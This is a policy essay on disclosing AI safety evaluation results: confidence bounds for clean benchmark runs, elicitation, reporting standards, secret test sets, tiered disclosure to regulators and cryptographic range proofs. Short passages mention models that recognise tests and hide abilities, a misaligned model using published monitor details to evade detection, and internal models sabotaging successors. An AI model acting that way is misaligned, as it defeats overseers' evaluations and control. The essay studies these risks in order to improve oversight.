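Some tests produce no harmful responses. If the responses are independent, the calculation for the inspector who found nothing hazardous in a sample of training documents also applies to these tests. Kaur applies it to AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests.

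| True rate of harmful responses | Chance that all 520 responses are safe | Prompts needed to bring this chance below 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |

A clean result on 520 prompts therefore supports the claim that the rate is below about 0.57 percent, or 1 in 174. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate it if a developer reports only "no harmful outputs observed."

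On this basis, Kaur argues against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. They can provide strong evidence about common failures, but no benchmark of affordable size would give an overseer much evidence about a failure that occurs once in 100,000 prompts. A developer that wants to rule out such a failure needs another kind of evidence. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Real attackers may write different ones, and a larger test of the same kind wouldn't show how the model responds to them.

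### How hard the testers tried

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to draw it out. Drawing out an ability, which evaluators call elicitation, includes writing good prompts, giving the model tools and switching off its safeguards.

The format of a test can also hide a change in ability, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) show in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI reported that its model o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which the model picks one answer from a list. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version that asks for every correct answer. When SecureBio tested the models that way, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only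 later, but a reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress from o1 to o3.

Full details of elicitation might help an attacker, or reveal techniques that rivals would like to copy. Kaur's method suggests a way to show how good the testers were without publishing their prompts. Suppose a team runs a campaign, trying for a week to make a model do something dangerous. Let q₁ be the chance that such a campaign succeeds against a model that is dangerous, and q₀ the chance that it appears to succeed against one that is acceptably safe. When a campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by

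(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

In Kaur's illustration, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, so one failed campaign reduces the odds ninefold. If q₀ were 0.85, it would reduce them by only a third, because the campaign would usually succeed against either kind of model. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a test is informative.

A developer can estimate q₁ by running the campaign against a reference model known to have the ability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate. Estimating q₀ is harder because someone has to decide which models are acceptably safe. The developer must also count each campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply.

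The estimate assumes that the new model behaves in tests as the reference model did. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A dangerous model that recognised the test might hide its ability, and the failed campaign would then be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

A yes-or-no answer about elicitation is a poor substitute for these rates. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits academic AI evaluations for whether researchers disclosed conditions such as the model's reasoning mode and its access to tools. The paper acknowledges that its yes-or-no entries don't show whether prompts were badly designed. Similarly, a developer could truthfully say it gave the model tools even if it set them up poorly.

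### What reporting standards require and developers omit

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out STREAM, the most detailed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests. Its first version covers question-based tests of chemical and biological ability and has 28 criteria in six groups. Twenty-three experts from government, industry and research commented on it.

| Group | Examples of what the report should contain |
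|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The kind of attacker, the score that would rule the ability in or out, one example question |
| Test and marking | Number of questions, answer format, who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Performance | Average or best score, confidence interval, number of runs |
| Comparison | Experts' scores on the same test, or a reason for leaving them out |
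| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and the evidence that would have changed it |

STREAM gives a developer half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting all of it. The developer has to put everything in one document, even if the test's designers have already published some of it. STREAM assesses only the report, so a developer that thoroughly described a badly designed test could still score well.

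Reed and colleagues applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. At least one developer met 16 of 23 criteria partly or fully, but no single evaluation met that many. The best-documented evaluation in OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best in Google's met 5 of 19.

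No developer met the remaining seven. None printed an example question, described its elicitation in full or explained concretely which results would have changed its conclusion. Google also compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests, and the gaps on the other three were small enough that chance might explain them. A reader of Google's report would have learned that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

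Anthropic disclosed that one private test of knowledge about biological weapons had 33 questions. It gave no example questions, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the test covered simple facts or detailed planning. But the number of questions alone lets them estimate how precise a score is. A score near 50 percent on 33 questions has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 34 to 66 percent, so such a test can show only large differences.

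Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but newer audits still find basic numbers missing. In a preliminary review of nine developers' documents, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful responses and the exact number of trials. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results, most of them not from safety tests. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing, such as the limit on answer length. Some settings may have been lost when results were added to the database, which draws partly on leaderboards.

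Developers documented their tests less fully than outside evaluators did. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. The outside evaluators had supplied about 17 percent of the basic settings, and the developers none. In about half of the cases where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether scores differ because the model changed or only because the test did.

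### The case for withholding test details

Developers have good reasons to keep some test material secret. For example, published questions can end up in training data and distort later scores. If the developer's model can answer 18 percent of unfamiliar questions, but was trained on 200 of the 1,000 test questions and gets all of those right, it will score about 34 percent, well above the threshold. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they scored adequately disclosed overlap between training and test data.

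Some material is also dangerous in itself. A question about a difficult step in making a weapon can reveal which step matters, and a good answer may explain how to do it. Prompts that got past a model's safeguards may work again after release. A published list of the topics on which a model gave the most harmful help would show attackers where to start.

STREAM allows for these concerns. A developer can black out the name of a pathogen and most of the answer in an example task, provided the example still shows how difficult the task is. It can also withhold methods of bypassing safeguards and other sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

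Publishing one test question has little effect on scores if the test is long. A model that memorised the question could gain at most 0.1 percentage points on a 1,000-question test, but about 3 points on a 33-question test. With a test that short, the developer would do better to retire the question after publishing it.

However, keeping a test secret makes its mistakes harder to find. Outsiders can't see that an answer key is wrong, or that the questions have little to do with the danger they are supposed to measure. An independent reviewer who sees the whole test can catch such mistakes without making the test public.

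None of this justifies withholding the number of questions, the number of attempts, the confidence interval or the threshold, because these numbers contain no test material and training on them would give a model no advantage.

### Scores that kept a test valid

A test can lose its value even if nobody sees the questions, because the scores reveal information about it. This problem arose in machine-learning competitions more than ten years ago. On the competition website Kaggle, participants submitted answers to a test, and the organiser published their scores on a leaderboard but hid the correct answers.

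Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a participant who knows nothing about them submits 400 sheets of random answers. She reverses every answer on the sheets that score below half, then answers each question with the majority answer across all 400 sheets. That sheet will score about 69 percent on the leaderboard, but she would still get only about half of any new questions right. Kaggle limited how often people could submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reported scores. It also held back part of the test for the final ranking.

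*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a rule for publishing coarser scores. The organiser chooses a step η. If a new submission's error rate is more than η below the participant's best published rate, the organiser publishes the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old rate. With a step of 1 percentage point, a first submission with an error rate of 27.3 percent appears as 27. A second at 26.8 percent still appears as 27, and a third at 25.8 percent appears as 26.

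This defeats the participant with the random sheets. If the step is 5 points and her first sheet scores close to half, the other 399 will most likely never change her published score, so she can't tell which of them to reverse.

The rule works because a score can improve by a full step only a limited number of times, so there are relatively few sequences of scores that a participant could see. For k submissions and n test questions, Blum and Hardt proved that the largest error on the leaderboard grows no faster than

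(log k / n)^(1/3)

With Kaggle's scoring method, the possible error can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 to 2,500 submissions would raise it fivefold, compared with about a fifth under the Ladder, an alternative method. In a simulated attack, Kaggle's scores quickly became unreliable while the Ladder's stayed nearly right. On real submissions from a Kaggle competition with little overfitting, the two methods gave statistically indistinguishable leaderboards.

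Participants can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses a similar problem for researchers. A researcher often looks for patterns in one part of a dataset and checks them on another, the holdout. If she keeps adjusting her analysis after each check, she may end up with a pattern that exists only in the holdout. The paper's method, Thresholdout, lets her use the holdout only through a program that compares the two parts. If a pattern is about equally strong in both, the program only confirms this. If not, it returns the pattern's strength in the holdout with random noise added. The number of checks it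 can answer reliably grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that only a limited number of the patterns she checks differ noticeably between the two parts. In a small experiment on artificial data, repeated checks against an ordinary holdout produced misleading results, and Thresholdout prevented this.

Blackwell's theorem still holds here, because the organiser keeps the exact scores and coarsens only what participants can react to.

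The same idea could apply to a safety test that an outside body keeps secret while a developer submits one version of a model after another. Dwork and colleagues show that if the earlier feedback could have taken at most N forms, the chance of a misleading result is at most N times what it would be on a fresh test. Ten pass-or-fail verdicts can take 1,024 forms, so a one-in-a-million chance would rise to at most about one in a thousand. Ten scores to the nearest tenth of a percent could take about 10³⁰ forms, which would make the bound too large to be useful. The outside body could give the developer only the verdicts and give the overseer the exact scores.

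Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. They guard against learning from scores, whereas the main worry today is that models train on the questions themselves. Benchmark makers therefore focus on protecting the questions. Some keep all or part of a test private, and some regularly replace old questions. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold the questions and control who can use them.

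### What outside evaluators should see

An outside evaluator can check facts that a developer shouldn't publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for third-party audits that verify developers' safety claims using secure access to non-public information. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three levels of such information, covering training data, the deployed system, safeguards and the developer's own tests. The levels for the developer's tests are as follows.

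| Level | What the evaluator learns about the developer's own tests |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Statements about the tests, such as whether any results conflicted and which elicitation techniques the developer used |
| Substantial | Methods, number of test items, confidence intervals and how much of the relevant ground the test covered |
| Comprehensive | Full internal reports, transcripts of attacks and analyses of how well the safeguards worked |

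The proposal combines these with levels of access to the model. At the lowest level, evaluators can question the model, including versions without safeguards, and read its answers. At the middle level, they can also train it further and see the probabilities it assigns to possible words. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings. Charnock and colleagues suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for models with a large jump in ability. They consider the middle level clearly feasible for developers today.

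Giving evaluators more access brings more risk. Transcripts may contain dangerous information, and an evaluator who works for several companies could accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and records of who opened which file.

The number of test items and the confidence intervals seem to be on the wrong level, though. They are among the least sensitive facts in an evaluation report, and results are hard to interpret without them. Charnock and colleagues' example of the minimal level is OpenAI's assurance to METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own. Such an assurance can be true and still hide an important disagreement. Suppose a model answers 18 of 100 questions correctly on an evaluator's test and 26 of 100 on the developer's.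 Chance could easily explain the difference, so the developer can truthfully report no contradiction, although its own result is above the 25 percent threshold. If the developer shared its score and the number of items, the two could combine their tests or run a larger one.

Evaluators also need time to use what they learn. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is rarely enough to design a new test or repeat one that went wrong.

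### Models that developers use themselves

Developers also use their models to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next model. A faulty or malicious model doing this work could damage its successor before anyone outside the developer had tested either. California and New York require confidential summaries of the risks from such internal use, but California's law doesn't specify which facts a summary should contain.

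Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest that developers report on capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. For example, developers would report how internal models score on a few public tests, what share of changes to the training software a human expert reviews, which uses are prohibited and roughly how many employees have access. They would update the test scores after each major change to a model and at least every 90 days. The public would get general summaries, while regulators or trusted third parties would get the sensitive details.

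Some of these facts are useful even in coarse form. One disclosure in the proposal is whether models generally work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Each band is many times longer than the one before, but an overseer who saw a move from minutes to hours would still know that supervision had changed.

The share of changes that humans review is less informative on its own. If experts review 95 percent of the changes that models make in a month, 500 go unreviewed when the total is 10,000, but only five when it is 100. An overseer therefore needs at least a rough total, and would also want to know whether the unreviewed changes affect anything important.

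Developers may worry that a detailed account of internal use would reveal their research plans. Charnock and colleagues add that news that a developer has shifted a lot of computing power to internal research could push rivals to speed up theirs. They suggest that developers publish relative figures, or give exact figures only to a regulator.

Publishing details of the monitoring systems carries another risk, because a misaligned model might use them to avoid detection. But outsiders can find weaknesses that the developer missed. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A developer could publish the results of such a test without describing the attacks. If its monitor caught 95 of 100 planted sabotage attempts, a reader could calculate that the true detection rate is probably between 89 and 98 percent, while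 a model trying to evade detection would learn nothing about how the monitor works.

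## Exact figures for regulators, coarse figures for the public

A developer that publishes only its monitor's detection rate can still show a regulator the five sabotage attempts that got through. This is tiered disclosure, which the EU's Model Documentation Form also uses for parameter counts and training compute. The argument for it rests on four premises:

1. The regulator needs the exact figure.
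2. The public can manage with a coarse one.
3. The regulator can keep the exact figure secret.
4. The regulator will act on what it learns.

If all four conditions hold, tiered disclosure protects developers with little loss of safety. If the regulator doesn't act on the exact figures, tiering can do harm, because people who might have raised the alarm see only a range.

### Who needs the digits

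A band with an edge at the EU threshold is enough to show whether a model exceeds that threshold, so a regulator needs exact figures mainly to catch false reports. Any digits that don't help with this only add to the confidential information the regulator must protect.

Most members of the public don't need training compute reported to more than one significant digit. But they rely on outside evaluators, so numbers that are harmless to disclose, such as how many questions a test has, belong in the public tier. Researchers who track the growth of compute are harder to accommodate, because they need about as much precision as a rival does.

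*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the FactSheet, a public form with 23 open-ended questions that US cities and states ask their AI software vendors to complete. The form has to serve several kinds of reader at once. The study draws on 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with 19 vendors and officials. Officials wanted to assess risks, while vendors often saw the form as marketing or a low-risk obligation, and many answers lacked the detail on design and testing that officials needed. Vendors withheld detail partly because they feared lawsuits and competitors.

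This supports giving officials a separate, confidential version. But the officials in the study were customers, not regulators. A city buying AI software would gain nothing from figures that only a regulator can see, so the designers of a tiered system have to decide which tier such buyers belong to.

### What the confidentiality rules say

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to secure the data they obtain against cyberattack. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it for that purpose. Deletion limits what a thief could steal, but it may also force an official comparing a developer's reports over several years to request the old ones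 again.

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article favours companies, because the Act doesn't define "strictly necessary" and a bare claim of secrecy is often enough to obstruct access. The legal text supports only part of this. It limits what authorities may request, but it doesn't let a company refuse a request because the answer is a trade secret. A company could still dispute whether the request was necessary, and might benefit from the delay.

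Article 78 also doesn't specify what happens when a journalist asks the Commission for a developer's documents. The EU's general law on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, requires the Commission to refuse if releasing them would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer may redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

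SB 53 doesn't expressly entitle the state to see that full version. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to give the Attorney General access to their unredacted safety protocols, according to the California Legislature. Under SB 53, the Attorney General would probably have to open an investigation and use the state's general subpoena powers to see the full version, and until then only the developer knows whether its redactions were justified.

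The right to redact covers only published documents, as Martinez notes in a law review article. But a developer has little need to redact what it sends the state, because its regular report on internal use is only a summary and the law doesn't specify how much detail to include.

SB 53 exempts these summaries from California's Public Records Act, along with reports of critical safety incidents and reports from employees. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need may read the reports on internal use. The office and the Attorney General may share incident and employee reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. California therefore has the confidentiality rules that tiered disclosure needs, but its officials still don't receive the exact figures.

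### Bond trades and chemical stores

US corporate bonds mostly trade between dealers and their customers rather than on an exchange, and buyers once had little way to see what others had paid. Since July 2002, dealers have reported their trades to TRACE, a system run by the industry's self-regulatory body, now called FINRA. FINRA receives the exact size of every trade. The public sees the price, but sizes above a cap are shown only as exceeding it. The cap is $5 million for bonds with good credit ratings and $1 million for riskier ones.

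The cap protects dealers who take on large positions. A dealer that buys $30 million of a rarely traded bond from a pension fund has to find other buyers. Rivals who knew the amount could guess that the dealer was under pressure to sell, and could offer it less for the bond. Expecting this, the dealer would pay the pension fund less.

FINRA's predecessor phased in the publication of bond trades, so economists could compare bonds whose trades were public with similar bonds whose trades weren't. Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2006) found that insurers' trading costs fell by about half for bonds with published prices and by about a fifth for other bonds, perhaps because investors could use the published prices to value those too. In Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri's (2007) study of 120 medium-grade bonds, publication lowered trading costs, except for very large trades and bonds that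 hardly ever traded, and didn't increase trading volume.

Asquith, Covert and Pathak (2013) found a less favourable result for risky bonds. In the last group to become public, which consisted mainly of such bonds, prices on the same day varied about 25 percent less, which was fairer to buyers, but trading activity fell by 41 percent, apparently because some dealers lost interest. All three studies compare capped publication with no publication, so none of them shows how much the cap itself helped. In 2019 FINRA consulted on a trial that would have raised the caps and delayed publication of the largest trades, but never ran it.

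An AI regulator could copy two other features of TRACE. When two dealers trade with each other, both report the trade, and the regulator can compare their reports. Only the developer reports its compute, but if cloud companies also had to report the computing time they sold to each developer, officials could make a similar comparison, though not for a developer like Google that runs its own data centres. TRACE also releases exact trade sizes later, originally after 18 months. Researchers could study trends in AI with exact compute figures that were two years old, when rivals would usually have less to gain from them.

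In the other precedent, officials themselves receive coarse figures. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) of 1986 requires sites that store large amounts of hazardous chemicals to report them each year to the state, local emergency planners and the fire department, usually on a form called Tier II. Federal rules let operators report amounts as range codes, one of which covers 100,000 to 499,999 pounds.

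A fivefold range in the reported amount is good enough for much of an emergency plan. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the amount that explodes, so that distance varies only 1.7-fold across the range. Firefighters who need to know more can ask to inspect the site, and the operator must let them in and show them where the chemicals are.

EPCRA is stricter than SB 53 about secrets. An operator can keep a chemical's name out of the public report but must send the name and a justification to the federal Environmental Protection Agency. Anyone may petition the agency to review the claim.

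Evidence on how well Tier II works comes from accidents rather than controlled comparisons. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The company had told the state that it stored up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, but federal investigators found that the firefighters lacked training and planning for such a fire. A more exact figure would have made no difference, because nobody had used the existing one to plan. The following year, the state's attorney general ruled that Texas could withhold the inventories from the public on security grounds, so worried residents had to ask the companies directly.

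### When the regulator leaks, or does nothing

Regulators sometimes fail to protect confidential information. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system companies use to file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They stole unpublished earnings announcements, which traders used to make more than $4 million, according to charges the Commission brought in 2019. An AI regulator holding exact figures from every leading developer would be an even more attractive target, particularly for foreign governments.

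The regulator can reduce this risk by having its inspectors read the exact figures on the developer's premises, as firefighters can at a chemical site, and take away only their conclusions. This slows inspections and makes it hard to compare one developer's figures with another's.

Slower inspections matter because regulators have few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline, so CAISI's capacity would limit how well the framework worked. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and CAISI has one team that needs a month per model. The team can examine 12 of the 30 models, and the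 other 18 are released unexamined, even if their developers supplied exact figures.

More staff would help, and the number needed is modest because there are only about five leading developers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. But more staff can't make up for powers that regulators lack. In a letter to the Senate in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups argued that transparency will keep falling short unless Congress adds binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

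A regulator may also come to see things as the industry does. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies. The pool of experts is also small. Among the people who wrote or advised on Ziosi and colleagues' guide to implementing SB 53, one now works at the state office that receives the reports, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. These jobs aren't evidence of bias, but secrecy makes bias harder to detect because outsiders can't see what a regulator chose to ignore.

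One remedy is to give the exact figures to more than one authority. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have let state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' reports, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A state official could then act if the federal government didn't. But each added recipient could also leak the figures.

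Employees are a further safeguard because they can compare what the company reports with what they see at work. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that they have reasonable cause to believe the developer poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law.

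The loss of outside researchers as a second check is harder to compensate for. Suppose a regulator catches 70 percent of false reports and outsiders, working independently, catch half. Together they miss 15 percent. If tiered disclosure gives outsiders only figures too coarse to disprove, the regulator alone misses 30 percent. In practice the increase would be smaller, because both would tend to catch the same obvious errors.

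A middle tier for vetted researchers would restore part of that check. The EU already has one for large online platforms, which must give approved researchers access to internal data for studying systemic risks. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers work with confidential business records. Neither arrangement helps journalists or amateurs without approval, and a regulator that chose the researchers could leave out its critics.

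### How anyone can know that a coarse figure is true

Someone with the exact figure can check a published range such as "100 to 500 billion parameters" and tell the public, who can't check it themselves, whether it is right.

The simplest check is to inspect the developer's records. Under the *Transparency Chapter* of the European Union's Code of Practice, signatories keep their documentation as evidence of compliance and protect it from unintended alteration. If a developer lists 1,000 training jobs and understates the compute for 20 of them, an inspector who recalculates 100 jobs at random has an 88 percent chance of picking at least one of the 20. But sampling the list cannot reveal jobs that the developer left off it.

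To find missing computing jobs, an inspector has to start from records that the developer didn't prepare for the inspection, such as invoices for cloud computing or electricity. At 4×10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, the hypothetical developer's 4.3×10²⁵ FLOP would take about 30 million chip-hours. If its invoices show 40 million, it has to account for the other 10 million. Some of those hours may have gone to failed experiments, which don't count towards the EU threshold. Inspection can therefore establish that a figure agrees with independent records, but it can't rule out computing that appears in none of them.

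An independent auditor can examine a developer's records and publish an opinion, for example that the reported band is correct, so that people who never see the records still benefit from the inspection. This could work now for a parameter count, which an auditor can read from the model's files. Compute is harder to audit because the auditor has to judge which operations to include. Readers also have to trust an auditor whom the developer usually chooses and pays. If a regulator assigned auditors at random, developers couldn't choose a lenient one.

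Cryptography can remove some of this need for trust. The developer first publishes a commitment, a number that fixes its answer without revealing it. A common type, the Pedersen commitment, is

C = gˣ × hʳ

Here x is the secret figure, r is a random number the developer also keeps secret, and g and h are public. The calculations use a system where multiplying is easy but working out an exponent is practically impossible. The commitment reveals nothing about x, because every possible x gives the same C for some r. The developer also can't change its answer later, because to find a second x and r that give the same C, it would have to work out which power of g equals h, and nobody knows how to do that with today's computers.

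A range proof then shows that the hidden figure lies in a stated band. Suppose the developer wants to prove that x, the parameter count in billions, is between 100 and 500. It has to show that x − 100 and 500 − x are both non-negative. Anyone can calculate commitments to these two numbers by dividing C by g¹⁰⁰ and g⁵⁰⁰ by C. The developer proves that each number can be written with nine binary digits, which means that it is between 0 and 511. To do this, the developer commits to each digit separately, then proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits form that number in binary.

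For the invented model, x is 400. The two numbers are 300 and 100, or 100101100 and 001100100 in binary. Both fit into nine digits, so the proof works. If the true count were 600, the second number would be −100, which in this arithmetic wraps around to an enormous positive number. That number doesn't fit into nine digits, so the developer couldn't produce a valid proof.

A range proof for a 64-digit binary number takes up less than 700 bytes with a method called Bulletproofs, and a computer can check it in a fraction of a second. The cryptocurrency Monero uses range proofs to hide the size of payments while showing that nobody has created money by paying a negative amount. A future quantum computer might let a developer forge a proof, but it couldn't extract the secret figure from a Pedersen commitment.

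However, a range proof shows only that the committed number is within the band. A developer whose model has 600 billion parameters can commit to 400 billion and truthfully prove that this number is between 100 billion and 500 billion. Monero avoids this problem because its network also checks that the hidden amounts entering and leaving each payment balance, but no similar check shows that a developer's commitment matches its real model.

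An auditor could check the true count once and sign the commitment to confirm that it matches. The developer could then prove different facts to different readers without another audit. It might show the EU that its compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP and show New York that it is below 10²⁶. It could also prove that its committed figures for parameters, tokens and compute agree to within 30 percent under the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Every further proof narrows the range of possible values, though, so someone would have to limit how many the developer gives.

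Researchers are also working on ways to prove how a model was trained, so that an auditor wouldn't need to vouch for the figure. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented in 2024, can prove that a developer carried out each step of training correctly. It took about 15 minutes to prove each step for a network with 10 million parameters. The hypothetical model has 40,000 times as many parameters and would need a very large number of steps. Even a complete proof of one training run wouldn't show that the developer had no other, larger model.

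### Who would get access under the 2026 proposals

California has begun to create a profession of AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first law, which requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. They must report annually on their methods and any changes in their funding, and may redact those reports on much the same terms that SB 53 gives developers.

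According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), AB 1405 requires a public agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing covered audits from then on. OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes a confidentiality duty for auditors and a 12-month ban on taking a job with a company after auditing it.

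SB 813 states that it doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. The audits it covers assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could examine whether a developer followed its safety framework but wouldn't necessarily check a figure the developer had published voluntarily.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

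| Bill | Who would examine the models | Main condition for developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to satisfying all four premises of the argument for tiered disclosure. Officials working inside a company could see exact figures without copying them to a government database, and the Commerce Secretary could act on what they found. CAISI could also limit the growth of a company's model capabilities, or of the inputs to their development, and would need precise figures to enforce those limits. But most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, and officials who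 spend every day at a company may come to identify with it.

Other proposals differ on how much the government should learn and what it could do. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. If it did, even a regulator with exact figures could do little with them.

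Voluntary audits may arrive before any of this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). They have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the underlying accord as "nonbinding", so no court could enforce it against a company that dismissed its auditor after an unwelcome finding.

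## How to weigh lost oversight against leaked information

Whoever designs a disclosure form has to decide how exact each answer must be, often before anyone knows how well the audits and confidentiality rules will work. A regulator can settle much of this choice without deciding whether an overseer's mistakes are worse than a leak to rivals or attackers, provided it works in the right order:

1. List the decisions that each reader makes with the figure.
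2. For every candidate format, measure the overseer's loss (the share of extra wrong decisions) and the gain to a rival or attacker.
3. Drop the dominated formats.
4. Weigh one harm against the other only for the formats that remain.

The list comes first because, as Abowd and Hawes point out, no single number describes how useful a set of statistics is, since that depends on who uses it and for what. They also argue that an agency trades off accuracy, confidentiality and the quantity of figures it publishes. For the same risk, it can publish a few accurate figures or many rough ones. The EU's Model Documentation Form coarsens the parameter count, but an extra line for inference compute undoes that coarsening. A designer who started from the national authorities' decisions would at least have asked which decisions needed that line.

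### Five formats for training compute

Suppose an official must decide whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, while a rival wants to estimate the model's compute as precisely as possible. As in the earlier illustration, models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and developers know their models' compute exactly. Before any disclosure, the rival knows only that the model's compute lies somewhere in this thousandfold range.

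| What the developer reports | Official's wrong decisions | Rival's remaining range (top ÷ bottom) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether compute exceeds 10²⁵, yes or no | 0% | 46 |
| A band from one power of ten to the next | 0% | 10 |
| The nearest power of ten, on a logarithmic scale | 16.7% | 7 |
| One significant figure | 0.7% | 1.4 |
| Two significant figures | 0.07% | 1.04 |

The last column is an average on a logarithmic scale. For example, a "yes" leaves the rival with a hundredfold range, and a "no" leaves a tenfold range.

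With a yes-or-no answer, the official makes no mistakes and the rival learns less than under any other format, so the regulator can choose it without weighing lost oversight against leaked information. Rounding to the nearest power of ten is a poor choice because power-of-ten bands give the official better information and tell the rival slightly less.

This result holds only if the official is the only overseer on the list. Suppose a researcher is also following a developer that starts at 2×10²⁴ FLOP and triples its compute every year. From the five yearly answers, which would be no, no, yes, yes and yes, the researcher could tell when the developer crossed the threshold but not how fast its compute grew. To support that research, the regulator has to give the researcher a more exact figure.

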